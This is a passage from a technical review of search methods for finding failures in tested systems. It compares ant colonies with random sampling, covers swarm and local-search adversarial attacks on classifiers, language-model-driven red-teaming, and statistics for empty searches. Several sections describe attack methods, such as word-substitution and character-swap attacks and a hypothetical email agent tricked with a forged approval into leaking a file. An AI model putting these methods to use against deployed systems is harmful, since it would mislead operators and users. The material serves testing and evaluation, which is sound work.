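A program can calculate a formula's robustness by starting with the innermost conditions and working outwards. For the condition "speed is below 120", the margin at any moment is 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the specified period, and "at some point" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

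Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a simulated automatic transmission as an example. The tester controls the throttle for 30 seconds. The requirement is that the car always stays below 120 km/h or the engine always stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute, so a run fails only if it exceeds both limits. With v(t) for the speed of the car and ω(t) for that of the engine at time t, the robustness is

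max( min_t (120 − v(t)), min_t (4,500 − ω(t)) )

Three invented runs show how this works.

| Top speed of the car | Top speed of the engine | Speed margin | Engine margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 4,200 | 15 | 300 | 300 |
| 124 | 4,450 | −4 | 50 | 50 |
| 126 | 4,530 | −6 | −30 | −6 |

The second run still meets the requirement because the engine stays below its limit. The example also shows another form of the scaling problem from the earlier transmission example, where both limits had to hold and the smaller speed margin dominated the score. In this case the larger engine margin dominates, so the car's speed doesn't affect the search until the engine is close to its limit.

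### Ants against random sampling in S-TaLiRo

S-TaLiRo is a falsification tool that simulates a system, calculates the robustness of each run and uses that value to choose the next input. *S-TaLiRo*, by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, describes an early version that let users choose between an ant colony and a Monte Carlo method. If the tool finds no violation, it returns the run with the lowest robustness, which shows where the safety margin is smallest.

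Annapureddy and Fainekos had introduced the ant colony for this purpose in 2010. Annapureddy (2011), in *S-Taliro*, explains the method and reports detailed experiments. The tool represents an input such as the throttle by its values at a few points in time and draws a smooth curve through them. For each point, it divides the permitted range into ten equal intervals, each with its own pheromone value. In every round, each of 20 ants chooses one interval per point, without guidance. The best ant of the round and the best ant so far then deposit pheromone.

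Annapureddy compared the colony with uniform sampling, which does not use earlier results, and with a Monte Carlo method, which moves randomly from one input to another but favours inputs with lower robustness. The Monte Carlo method therefore uses the same score as the ants but no pheromone. Each method had 100 runs per test, with up to 1,000 simulations per run. The tests covered 16 combinations of a requirement and an input range across three systems: the delta-sigma modulator (a circuit that converts signals), an object moving through a grid of cells, and the automatic transmission.

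| Test | Uniform sampling, hits in 100 runs | Monte Carlo | Ant colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulator, inputs up to 0.45 | 82 | 78 | 96 |
| Modulator, inputs up to 0.40 | 37 | 63 | 98 |
| Modulator, inputs up to 0.35 | 0 | 32 | 82 |
| Navigation 1 | 27 | 43 | 66 |
| Navigation 2, 3 and 4 | 100 each | 100 each | 100 each |
| Navigation 5 | 9 | 46 | 61 |
| Transmission 1 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Transmission 2 | 100 | 86 | 75 |
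| Transmission 3 | 0 | 82 | 30 |
| Transmission 4 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Transmission 5 and 8 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Transmission 6 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Transmission 7 | 97 | 100 | 84 |

The colony had the highest hit rate in six tests, tied in five and came behind at least one other method in five. It did best on difficult tests, but difficulty alone does not predict when it will do well. On the modulator with the smallest input range, it found a violation in 82 runs, compared with 32 for Monte Carlo and none for uniform sampling. Transmission 3 was also too hard for uniform sampling, but there Monte Carlo did much better than the colony.

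The colony also missed failures that random sampling found easily. On transmission 2, uniform sampling found the violation in every run, after 82 simulations on average. The colony missed it in 25 runs, each of which used all 1,000 simulations, but needed only about 55 on average in the other 75. This pattern would be expected if the ants sometimes settled on the wrong intervals. Annapureddy lists pheromone limits and regular resets as future work, so this colony had neither. Restarting it after a few hundred simulations would probably have helped.

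Some of the colonies' success cannot have come from pheromone. On the hardest modulator test and on transmission 3 and 4, uniform sampling found no violation in 100,000 simulations. In each of these tests, at least one colony found a violation in its first round, before any ant had deposited pheromone. The first rounds of all 100 colonies total only 2,000 simulations. If the ants had started with the same chance per simulation as uniform sampling, each of these three results would have had roughly a one in 50 chance of occurring.

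The most likely explanation is the division into ten intervals, which may have made extreme or otherwise dangerous inputs more common. Annapureddy's trials with other settings support this. On transmission 4, colonies with ten intervals found a violation in 560 of 2,000 runs, while those with 32, 60 or 90 intervals found none in 6,000. A finer division also spreads pheromone deposits over more options, so these trials cannot separate the effects of the encoding and the pheromone. To do that, a tester would have to run uniform sampling with the same ten intervals.

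The comparison may also favour the ants because Annapureddy tuned their settings on the same three systems, including the requirements in navigation 5 and transmission 4. The tuning took 24,000 runs of up to 1,000 simulations each. Annapureddy describes no similar tuning for the Monte Carlo method. Annapureddy also warns that the result on transmission 4 may be a special case. Hits on that test rose from 19 to 47 when only the best ant so far deposited pheromone, but on the modulator with ten intervals, deposits by the best ant of each round worked better.

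*Parameter Setting in Ant Colony-Based Software Testing*, by Domínguez Isidro, Sánchez García and Castillo Hernández, reviewed earlier work and also concluded that the effectiveness of ant colonies depends heavily on their settings. Few testers of AI models could carry out thousands of runs to find good settings, so most would have to use settings from another system. The experiments above give little reason to expect such settings to work equally well.

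### The falsification competitions

Developers of falsification tools compare their tools every year in a competition called ARCH-COMP. Eight tools took part in 2026, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes none of them as using an ant colony. Their search methods include simulated annealing, reinforcement learning, decision trees and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score to decide what to test next. One tool uses a language model to suggest inputs.

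S-TaLiRo's successor, Ψ-TaLiRo, competed using two methods based on statistical models of the score. This suggests that its developers now prefer other approaches, but it does not show that an ant colony would have lost, because teams choose which tools to enter and nobody entered one.

The competition allows a better comparison of this kind than most of the earlier experiments. Every tool gets ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers check the failing inputs that teams submit and also report results for uniform sampling. In the category with few restrictions on the inputs, uniform sampling made the transmission's engine exceed 4,750 revolutions per minute within ten seconds in all ten runs, after about eight simulations on average. ForeSee, a tool that combines a tree search over the parts of a requirement with numerical optimisation, did so in only seven.

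The order was reversed for a harder requirement, that the car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Uniform sampling never found a violation, while ForeSee found one in eight of ten runs. The ant colony in S-TaLiRo was therefore not unusual in missing some easy failures while finding harder ones. A tester can guard against this by trying a few dozen random inputs before starting a guided search.

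## What has been tried on learned systems, and how do other methods compare?

Most of the systems in those experiments follow rules or equations that engineers wrote. There is very little direct evidence about ant colony optimisation on systems that learn their behaviour from data. One Chinese study uses it to search for texts that language-processing models get wrong, and a few other papers use it for related purposes. Researchers have tried other swarm methods on learned models more often, but a simple local search has since matched or beaten several of them with far fewer queries.

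### Ant colonies and learned models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In *基于改进蚁群算法的对抗样本生成模型*, 刘, 吴 and 张 (2024) generate adversarial texts with an improved ant colony algorithm called IGAS. The words of the original text form the nodes of a graph, which the ants use to produce a changed text. The program then uses a dictionary of Chinese and Japanese characters to swap some characters for others that look similar. The tests covered black-box attacks on models for sentiment classification, dialogue summarisation and causal relation extraction. The abstract reports that the method was effective, but gives no success rates or query counts.

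The character swaps also make it hard to tell how much the ant colony search contributes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, note that attacks on single characters can achieve high success rates, although they often produce unnatural text and are easy to defend against. To measure the search's contribution, a tester would have to run the character swaps alone, then with randomly chosen word changes.

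*A Hybrid Ant Colony Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Omidi Nasab, Bastami and colleagues, 2026) uses ants to tune defences, choosing settings such as the mix of examples in adversarial training and the threshold at which a detector flags an input. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, then adjusts the defence while the system is in use. Accuracy under attack was 8% to 15% higher than with the baseline defences. The attacks came from existing methods, so this result doesn't show how well ants find failures.

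An experiment on driving tests came closer. Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, looked for the path on which another vehicle can approach an automated car while the car's sensors detect it as poorly as possible. They divided the space around the car into a grid and gave each step of length d the cost

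(k + P_D)/(k + 1) · d

Here P_D is the probability that the sensors detect the vehicle at that point, and k sets how much path length matters. With k = 0.5, a path through blind spots can be 2.8 times as long as one with a 90% detection probability and still get the same score.

In preliminary tests, Ponn and colleagues found an ant colony inferior to A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, in running time, quality and ease of choosing settings. A* always continues from the point with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. If this estimate is never too high, A* finds the lowest-cost path. But it requires the cost of each step, and a tester of an AI agent often gets a score only after a complete run. The comparison therefore shows that an ant colony is a poor choice when an exact method is available, but provides little evidence about black-box testing.

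Searches of preprints found no work that uses ant colony optimisation to look for failures of an image classifier, a learned driving system or a language model. The nearest result for language models, *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025), uses a language model to control simulated ants that follow pheromone trails to food. The searches were limited, and relevant work may exist under other names or in other languages, as the Chinese study illustrates.

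### Swarm attacks on image classifiers

Particle swarm optimisation keeps a group of complete solutions, called particles. In each round, every particle moves partly towards the best solution it has found and partly towards the best that any particle has found. *They Might Not Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019) used this method to make classifiers mislabel images. It scored each particle by the change in the classifier's confidence, minus a penalty for large changes to the image.

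An artificial bee colony also keeps complete solutions. The program picks a solution and changes one of its values from x to x + φ(x − y), where y is the corresponding value in another solution and φ is a random number between −1 and 1. It keeps the change if the score improves, and it tries more changes on better solutions. If a solution has not improved after a set number of tries, the program replaces it with a random one (the "scout bee" step). *ABCAttack* (Cao, Si and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the same three image collections.

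| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Larger photos (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 96.3% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Bee colony | 100% | 98.6% | 90.0% |

These success rates come from separate experiments, so they cannot be used to rank the methods, but they do show that these failures are fairly easy to reach. The search starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and uses the classifier's confidence as a graded score. A 90% success rate under these conditions is weak evidence that a swarm could find a rare failure with no nearby change in score to guide it.

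Both methods keep complete images rather than a pheromone table, so a combination of pixel changes that works can survive from one round to the next. In this respect they resemble the archive version of ACO for continuous settings more than the usual version, which keeps separate pheromone values. Their success is therefore only indirect evidence that pheromone helps.

### Changing words in a text

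Word substitution is closer to the problems researchers designed ACO for, because the search picks one option from a list for each word. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) adapted particle swarm optimisation to this task. They built the lists from a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning, and allowed substitutes that share all of these units with the original word in at least one sense. Each particle is a complete sentence that moves by copying words from the best sentence that it or the swarm has found.

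Zang and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 60 particles and up to 20 rounds, a full run checks about 1,200 sentences. The attack succeeded on every film review it tried against one sentiment classifier, a BiLSTM, which is an older type of network. They also tested the substitution lists and the search algorithm separately, which matters because a better list can make any search look good.

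Liu and colleagues then showed that a population was often unnecessary. Their local search starts from the original text and tries every permitted one-word change, including restoring an original word or replacing an earlier substitute. It keeps the best change and repeats until no change improves the score. In the earlier example of a threatening message with eight replaceable words and four synonyms for each, each step takes at most 32 queries. If three replacements are enough to fool the filter, the search needs at most 96 queries.

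Liu and colleagues compared search algorithms across five existing attack methods, eight datasets and 26 models. They kept each attack's list of substitutes and replaced only its search algorithm. Local search usually needed about a tenth as many queries as population-based searches, with the same or a higher success rate. It needed more queries than simple heuristics that settle one word at a time, but succeeded much more often.

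Local search works well here partly because the effects of different words often add up. If each change has a smaller effect when made after others, and at least one word has more than two substitutes, the local search reaches at least half of the highest possible score. Liu and colleagues show that the first condition can fail. In one film review, substituting the word "get" raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths, but by 4.8 millionths once the review also contained the substitute "cinema". They therefore proved a more general bound that allows for such interactions.

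A search can also be efficient when the model returns only a label. *TextLeak* (胡 and 占, 2024) first searches coarsely for a region of the text where changes are effective, then searches within that region for the smallest change that fools the model. On text classification, this took about 368 queries on average and succeeded in 96% of cases. A population-based method with a similar success rate needed about 19 times as many queries.

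These results don't cover ant colony optimisation, but they set a demanding baseline for it. They also qualify the earlier warning that local search takes too many queries in testing. Local search can need few enough queries to be practical when the starting text is already close to a failure and each word has only a few substitutes. It loses this advantage when several changes have an effect only together.

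For language models, a 2025 study applied a bee-colony search to multi-turn testing.

### Pheromone as a probability distribution

A pheromone table defines a probability for every scenario that an ant can build. Each update changes this distribution, so an ant colony can be seen as a method for learning which scenarios to sample. We can therefore compare ants directly with two standard methods.

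Stochastic gradient ascent adjusts numbers in the direction that should increase an average score. Meuleau and Dorigo, in *Ant Colony Optimization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, apply it to pheromone. Let P(s) be the probability that an ant builds scenario s, and f(s) the score of that scenario. The average score is

E = Σ_s P(s) · f(s)

The derivative of P(s) equals P(s) times the derivative of ln P(s). The derivative of E is therefore an average over scenarios too:

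∂E/∂τ_ij = average of f(s) · ∂ ln P(s)/∂τ_ij

An ant that builds one scenario provides a random estimate of this average, and the estimate is correct on average. If the ants follow pheromone alone, with an exponent of 1, and can use each decision point only once, the resulting update is

Δτ_ij = a · f(s) · (δ_ij − p_ij)/τ_ij

The step size a controls how quickly the table changes. δ_ij is 1 if the ant chose option j at point i and 0 if it chose another option there, and p_ij is the probability of that option before the choice. The corresponding update in Ant System, with one ant per round, is

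Δτ_ij = ρ · (δ_ij · f(s) − τ_ij)

Both rules raise the pheromone on choices that led to a good score and lower it on the alternatives. The evaporation rate ρ plays the same role as the step size a.

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for estimating the probability of rare events, is even closer to some ant colonies. In each round, the program samples many solutions, selects the best few and moves its probabilities towards the choices in them:

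p_ij ← (1 − ρ) · p_ij + ρ · q_ij

Here q_ij is the share of the selected solutions that contain option j at point i, and ρ again sets the speed. If the program selects only one solution, the rule is the same as in the simplified colonies that move a fixed share of pheromone to the rewarded choice. Dorigo, Zlochin and colleagues (2002) derived pheromone updates from gradient ascent and from the cross-entropy method.

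The earlier example with options A, B and C shows how similar the rules can be. Each option starts with pheromone 1, and B then appears in a scenario that scores 3. With ρ and a both at 0.2, Ant System deposits 0.6 on B.

| Rule | Probability of B after one good score | After two good scores | After ten rounds of zeros and one good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant System | 47% | 57% | 80% |
| Cross-entropy, one selected solution | 47% | 57% | Depends on how the program breaks ties |
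| Stochastic gradient ascent | 47% | 58% | 47% |

The last column shows a difference that matters for rare failures. Gradient ascent changes nothing after a score of zero. In Ant System, rounds of zeros leave the probabilities unchanged but reduce the total pheromone from 3 to about 0.3 in ten rounds, so the next deposit has a much larger effect. This would help if the first positive score came from a real failure, but a false alarm would skew the search just as strongly. A tester can avoid the problem by skipping evaporation in rounds without a positive score.

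Gradient ascent has its own weakness, because it can make pheromone levels negative. Every option that the ant passes over at a decision point loses the same amount of pheromone, because p_ij/τ_ij is one divided by the total pheromone at that point. In the first round of the example, this amount is 0.2. If the total were still 3 but option C had only 0.1, option C would drop to −0.1. Meuleau and Dorigo note this problem, and a pheromone floor like the one in Max-Min Ant System would prevent it.

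When gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method use the same table of separate values as the ants, they have the same difficulties with isolated failures and with choices that work only together.

### Does the ant metaphor hide a standard method?

Critics of nature-inspired algorithms object that the metaphors make familiar methods look new. Research on word-substitution attacks offers some support for this. Researchers have searched the same kind of space with ant colony and particle swarm algorithms, and *Black-box Word-level Textual Adversarial Attack Based On Discrete Harris Hawks Optimization*, by Wang, Niu and colleagues, uses an algorithm modelled on hunting hawks. A new metaphor does not show which part of the algorithm improves the search. It can also lead researchers to overlook the most relevant comparison, which for ant colony optimisation is often the cross-entropy method with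 the same encoding.

The objection is largely right about the pheromone update. But resembling another method doesn't make ACO less effective, and ACO also includes techniques for building solutions that aren't part of the update rule. Ants can exclude impossible events as they build a scenario, use guidance that depends on the scenario so far, and avoid repeating each other's choices through a local update. Meuleau and Dorigo argue that gradient methods offer ant researchers theory and ways to speed up learning, while ant algorithms offer gradient researchers practical techniques for large combinatorial problems.

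The ant metaphor is therefore a reason to describe the algorithm in plain terms and test its parts separately. If a cross-entropy search with the same options, guidance and number of queries finds as many failures, the ant colony's update rule gave no advantage. If both find more failures than random sampling from the same options, learning a distribution helped.

### Predicting failures before running the system

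The learned failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues cut the median number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for a simulated driving agent and 3,100 for the humanoid. The driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 random episodes, but with the predictor, finding a crash took about five. Across five versions of each agent, the factor ranged from 65 to 250 for driving and from 2,100 to 3,800 for the humanoid.

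Before each run, the program draws a new random set of starting conditions and picks the one with the highest predicted risk. Drawing new conditions each time partly protects against errors in the predictor, because the search does not keep returning to one input that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous.

The predictor starts with information from the failures of earlier versions, which an empty pheromone table lacks, and can apply it to untried inputs. If an earlier version fails on the same kinds of inputs but 100 times as often, it produces 100 times as many failures in the same number of episodes. The predicted probabilities may all be too high for the final agent, but the search uses only their order.

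Some of this benefit doesn't require a predictor. Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting conditions that had led to failures during training, beginning with the most recent. For the humanoid, this method took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, eleven times fewer than random testing. The predictor reduced that number by a further factor of about 300. A fair test of an ant colony would give it the same training data, for example as heuristic guidance. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly measure the value of the data.

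The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails. The program accepts risky starting conditions more often than safe ones, then weights each failure to correct for this. If it accepts one condition 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, a failure from the second counts five times as much. An ant colony could use a similar correction because the program can calculate the probability that an ant builds a given scenario, but the estimate would be very unstable if pheromone had made ants extremely unlikely to build some of the failing scenarios.

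Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use a search algorithm to maximise the predicted risk of failure, so they can compare many inputs without running the agent. Their method found 50% more failures than earlier techniques, and the failures were 78% more diverse on average. An ant colony could use such a predictor to assess thousands of scenarios for each one it tests on the real system, testing only the most promising. This would remove one of the main disadvantages of ACO, but the search would also favour scenarios whose risk the predictor overestimates.

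*DreamTest* (2026) warns that earlier evaluations may overstate how well such methods work. Labels recorded during training can be out of date, because the final agent may handle an input on which an earlier version failed. Searches that start from recorded failures can also get credit for finding them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns the inputs with the final agent and counts only new failures. Under these rules, its predictor still had the highest average accuracy on all three benchmarks, and its best combinations with search algorithms found more new failures on average than the alternatives. The predictor uses a learned model of the environment to simulate how an episode will unfold, which gives it more information than a single final score.

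Successful runs can also guide a search. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) favours inputs far from those the agent has already handled correctly, and also uses estimates of each task's difficulty. For example, if a braking controller stops safely at distances of 30, 31, 32 and 60 metres, testing 45 metres would be more informative than testing 33. Ordinary pheromone updates use little of this information, because a harmless run usually deposits less pheromone and the pheromone table has no measure of distance between inputs.

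### Adaptive stress testing and driving simulators

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. The search chooses disturbances step by step, such as sensor errors or sudden movements by other vehicles. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a reward that combines the likelihood of each disturbance with whether a failure occurred. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run that ends without a failure also receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which guides the search towards runs that come closer to failure.

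The likelihood term in the reward adds the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, so it favours the more likely of two crashes. Suppose one crash requires a single disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000, and another requires ten independent disturbances with a probability of one in four each. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first crash and −13.9 for the second, which is about 1,000 times less likely. A failure score based only on distance would treat the two crashes as equally good. Pheromone alone does not contain this likelihood information, but a tester could give it to the ants by using the probability of each event as heuristic guidance.

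*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps separate statistics for each sequence of choices it has explored. The tree can therefore record which events are dangerous only in combination, unlike a pheromone table with one value per event and step. However, it learns more slowly, because it does not apply results from one sequence to others that share some of the same events.

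If the simulator's internal state is hidden, the method instead controls the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it can replay any sequence exactly. It found several categories of near mid-air collisions involving a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and the results became part of the system's certification case. ACAS X is a control system rather than a typical learned model, but these results are still stronger evidence of practical use than any available for ant colony optimisation on learned systems.

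*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found failures that were more likely to occur, with less effort. Reinforcement learning and ACO are related, because Meuleau and Dorigo's gradient version of ACO is an instance of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. But a neural network can use the vehicles' positions and speeds to choose the next disturbance and apply what it learns to similar situations, whereas ACO has to learn each entry in its pheromone table separately.

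Other driving tests use simpler searches with better information about where to look. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) builds scenarios from real crash records, then uses simulated annealing to test the Baidu Apollo driving system as a black box. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) finds scenarios in which vehicles conflict, then changes them to cause collisions. On Apollo, this revealed up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods, with fewer simulations. An ant colony could also use conflicts to guide its search before it finds the first crash.

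### Search with language models

A language model can use the meaning of a scenario to decide what to try next. Suppose the email agent refuses to send a confidential file without a manager's approval. A language model that reads this reply can add a forged approval to the next scenario. An ant colony receives only the score, so it could find the forged approval only by chance, and only if the tester had included it among the options.

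*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* applies this kind of search to driving tests. A language model starts with a harmless traffic scene, uses traffic rules and accident records to invent a road user who creates a plausible danger, and writes that behaviour as simulator code. A second stage adjusts the paths of surrounding vehicles to block the tested car's view and leave it less room. Across several learned driving models, this exposed on average about 32% more severe collision cases than the best earlier methods. Accident records can guide this search from the first query, whereas pheromone can guide an ant colony only after some scenarios have scored better than others.

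Language models can still keep producing familiar attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats language model testing as a search with a fixed budget and explicit requirements for diversity and coverage. Among newer systems, the coding agent in *AutoRISE* also changes the search strategy itself, and *AICHILLES* stores different kinds of weaknesses separately.

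An ant colony could work alongside such a system by learning which sequences of its strategies succeed. The pheromone values would record results independently of the language model's memory and its bias towards familiar attacks. To test whether this record is useful, a tester could have the same language model choose from the same strategies with and without access to the pheromone values.

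## How can an evaluator tell whether pheromone helped, and what does an empty search show?

An evaluator can tell whether pheromone helps by running the search with and without it on a system whose failures are already known, keeping everything else equal. This experiment also measures how often the method finds failures that exist, which helps the evaluator interpret a search that finds nothing.

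### An experiment with planted failures

A tester can plant failures in the email agent with a few lines of code that leak the confidential file whenever a scenario meets a chosen condition. The code also sets the failure score. The table gives one possible condition for each kind of failure, assuming each scenario has 10 steps with 10 options per step.

| Planted failure | Condition for a leak | Failure score before the leak | Hit rate of uniform sampling in 10,000 queries |
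|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Particular options at six steps | Rises with each right option | 1% |
| Deep | The right option at each of the first eight steps | Counts right steps before the first mistake | 0.01% |
| Isolated | Particular options at four steps | Stays at zero | 63% |
| Masked | Particular options at four steps | Rises with harmless options at the same steps | 63% |

The tester draws new options for the condition in each run and gives every method the same ones. If a colony finds the isolated failure much more than 63% of the time, the encoding or the guidance is probably revealing its location. If the colony finds it less often than that, the pheromone may be hindering the search.

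Five versions of the search are enough to separate the likely causes of success.

| Version | What it uses | What a comparison with the full colony measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full colony | Options, guidance, restarts and pheromone | – |
| No deposits | The same, but pheromone stays at its starting values | The effect of learning through pheromone |
| Guidance and restarts only | Guidance, with new walks starting from the best partial scenarios so far | Whether a simpler memory would do as well |
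| Uniform sampling | The same options, chosen at random | The effect of everything except the encoding |
| Strong rival | The same options, with another search method | Whether a tester should use ants at all |

Ant colony optimisation should be compared with the best simple method for the system under test, such as local search for word substitutions. Uniform sampling must choose from the same options as the ants, so that both get any benefit of the encoding. Alba and Chicano used a partial version of this design when they discarded pheromone between stages.

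Researchers are planning a similar test for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Many fuzzers use coverage feedback, keeping inputs that reach new parts of the program and generating variants of them. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, propose running a fuzzer with and without this feedback from identical starting inputs. They will also use generated programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach. They published the plan before running the experiment, so it has no results yet.

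Every method should get the same total number of queries, including those used for tuning. If each run has 10,000 queries and tuning the colony took another 100,000, the other methods should also get 100,000 for tuning. The tester should tune on planted failures that don't appear in the final comparison. If the same settings work on 50 systems, tuning averages 2,000 queries per system, but the experiment has to show that the settings work on other systems.

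An evaluator knows exactly where failures written in code are, but the failures of a learned system may be less clearly defined. A second round could therefore use a model with failures planted by fine-tuning, or an older version of the system whose failures developers have already documented.

### What to report

The hit rate needs a confidence interval because it is uncertain when the number of runs is modest. If 64 of 100 runs find the failure, the 95% interval is about 54% to 73%, and if 13 of 20 do, it widens to about 43% to 82%. A tester needs about 93 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 50% and 70%.

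Giving each method the same planted locations makes the comparison more sensitive. For example, suppose that in 100 pairs of runs, the full colony alone finds the failure in 20 pairs, the version without deposits alone finds it in 8, and both or neither find it in the other 72. If pheromone had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4% of the time.

The average number of queries to the first failure can mislead if the tester includes only successful runs. In Annapureddy's second transmission test, this average favours the ant colony, at about 55 simulations against 82 for uniform sampling, but only the colony had unsuccessful runs. Dividing all simulations by the number of hits gives about 390 for the colony and 82 for uniform sampling. A tester can report this ratio and the median over all runs, counting each unsuccessful run as longer than the budget.

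The third number to report is how many distinct failure regions each method found. If the failures were planted, the tester already knows the regions and needs no rule for grouping failures. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) warn that slightly changing a failing input can produce many more failures with the same cause. Counting individual failures would have given their method a large lead, which they considered unrealistic. They instead measured how accurately each method's results could predict which inputs fail, and on that measure their method's advantage was between 2% and 14%.

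### False finds

A search that uses an automatic judge looks for answers with high scores, so it also finds answers that the judge wrongly scores high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares several judges with 6,642 human labels. One judge had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, so they resemble the answers a search would return. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, other judges were often about as accurate as random guessing.

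Changing the threshold at which a judge flags an answer did not solve the problem. Combining judges did not solve it either, because on some types of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Human ratings of harmfulness hardly rose as the attacks optimised their prompts further. A rising failure score is therefore weak evidence that a search is getting closer to a real failure.

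The study recommends collecting several flagged answers for each type of request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has a 20% chance of being harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. But ants following the same pheromone produce similar scenarios, and the judge may misread them all in the same way, so it is safer to collect the answers from separate runs of the colony.

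Invalid inputs also cause false finds. If a search alters an image of a 3 until it looks like an 8, a classifier that answers "8" has not made a mistake. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five test generators on three classification tasks with 220 human assessors. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, but even valid inputs did not always keep their expected label.

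Jodat and colleagues looked for rules that describe failures caused by unrealistic inputs. One of their test systems was an aircraft autopilot that must reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. It always failed if the pilot kept the nose pointing down and the throttle low for the first 300 seconds, but according to its handbook, the aircraft cannot climb under these conditions. The researchers learned 56 rules that predicted failure with complete confidence, and used the handbook to confirm that 47 of them described invalid tests. They could not confirm this for the other nine, which might point to real faults.

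A tester could use the same approach for the email agent. If every scenario with a disconnected mail server counts as a failure because the agent sends no reply, a rule learned from the results would make this obvious. The tester can then exclude these scenarios, but some invalid inputs should be tested separately because users and broken equipment can produce them.

To re-check a find, the tester should first compare the scenario with validity rules written before the search. A different judge and then a person should read the original answer without knowing which search method produced it. The tester should also rerun the scenario from the normal starting point to estimate how often the system fails. A few harmless reruns don't disprove the find, because the system may fail only some of the time. The hit rate should include only confirmed finds, and finds from every method should go through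 the same checks.

### What an empty search shows

If N independent random queries produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failing share p is below about 3/N. This rearranges the earlier rule that a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/p queries. For 2,000 queries, the limit is 0.15%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval with the upper limit 1 − (α/2)^(1/N), where α is the permitted error. With α = 0.05, this gives a slightly more cautious limit of 0.18%.

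This rule does not hold for ants that follow pheromone, because they visit some scenarios far less often than uniform sampling would. Suppose the agent fails whenever a scenario combines one particular option at step 1 with another at step 2, as 1% of all scenarios do. Suppose also that the colony has converged on different options at both steps, with a pheromone ceiling 26 times the floor. Each ant then picks both dangerous options with probability (1/35)², or 0.08%, so 1,000 queries miss the failure 44% of the time. A tester who applied the rule after such a miss would wrongly conclude that less than 0.3% of scenarios fail.

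A valid limit on the share of scenarios that fail must account for how rarely the search might build any one of them. If every ant builds each scenario with at least c times its probability under uniform sampling, N empty queries limit the failing share to about 3/(cN). When the same colony has converged at all ten steps, c can be as small as 1/280,000, so even 20,000 empty queries provide no useful limit.

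The remedy is again to reserve one ant in ten for uniform sampling, without pheromone or guidance. Then 2,000 of the 20,000 queries are independent and random, so the tester can use the limit of 0.15%.

However, 0.15% of the email agent's 10^10 scenarios is 15 million scenarios, so the result is no help in judging whether any failing scenario exists. It also applies to the tester's set of scenarios, not to the situations that users create. To put an upper bound on the failure rate in use, the tester would have to draw the reserved queries from real or realistic use.

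Published results do not always give enough information for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected results from several AI developers. An OpenAI result covered repeated attempts at one task, an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and challenges in a Gemini report had a limit of between 5 and 30 attempts. It would be wrong to treat any of these counts as a number of independent queries. A reported 0% can also be a rounded number. Testers should publish the exact counts, how they chose the queries and what they counted as a failure.

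A guided search that finds nothing can still be informative if the tester knows how well it finds real failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula that covers any search method. Let q₁ be the probability that a run reports a failure if the system has the problem, and q₀ the same probability if it does not. An empty run multiplies the odds that the problem exists by

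(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

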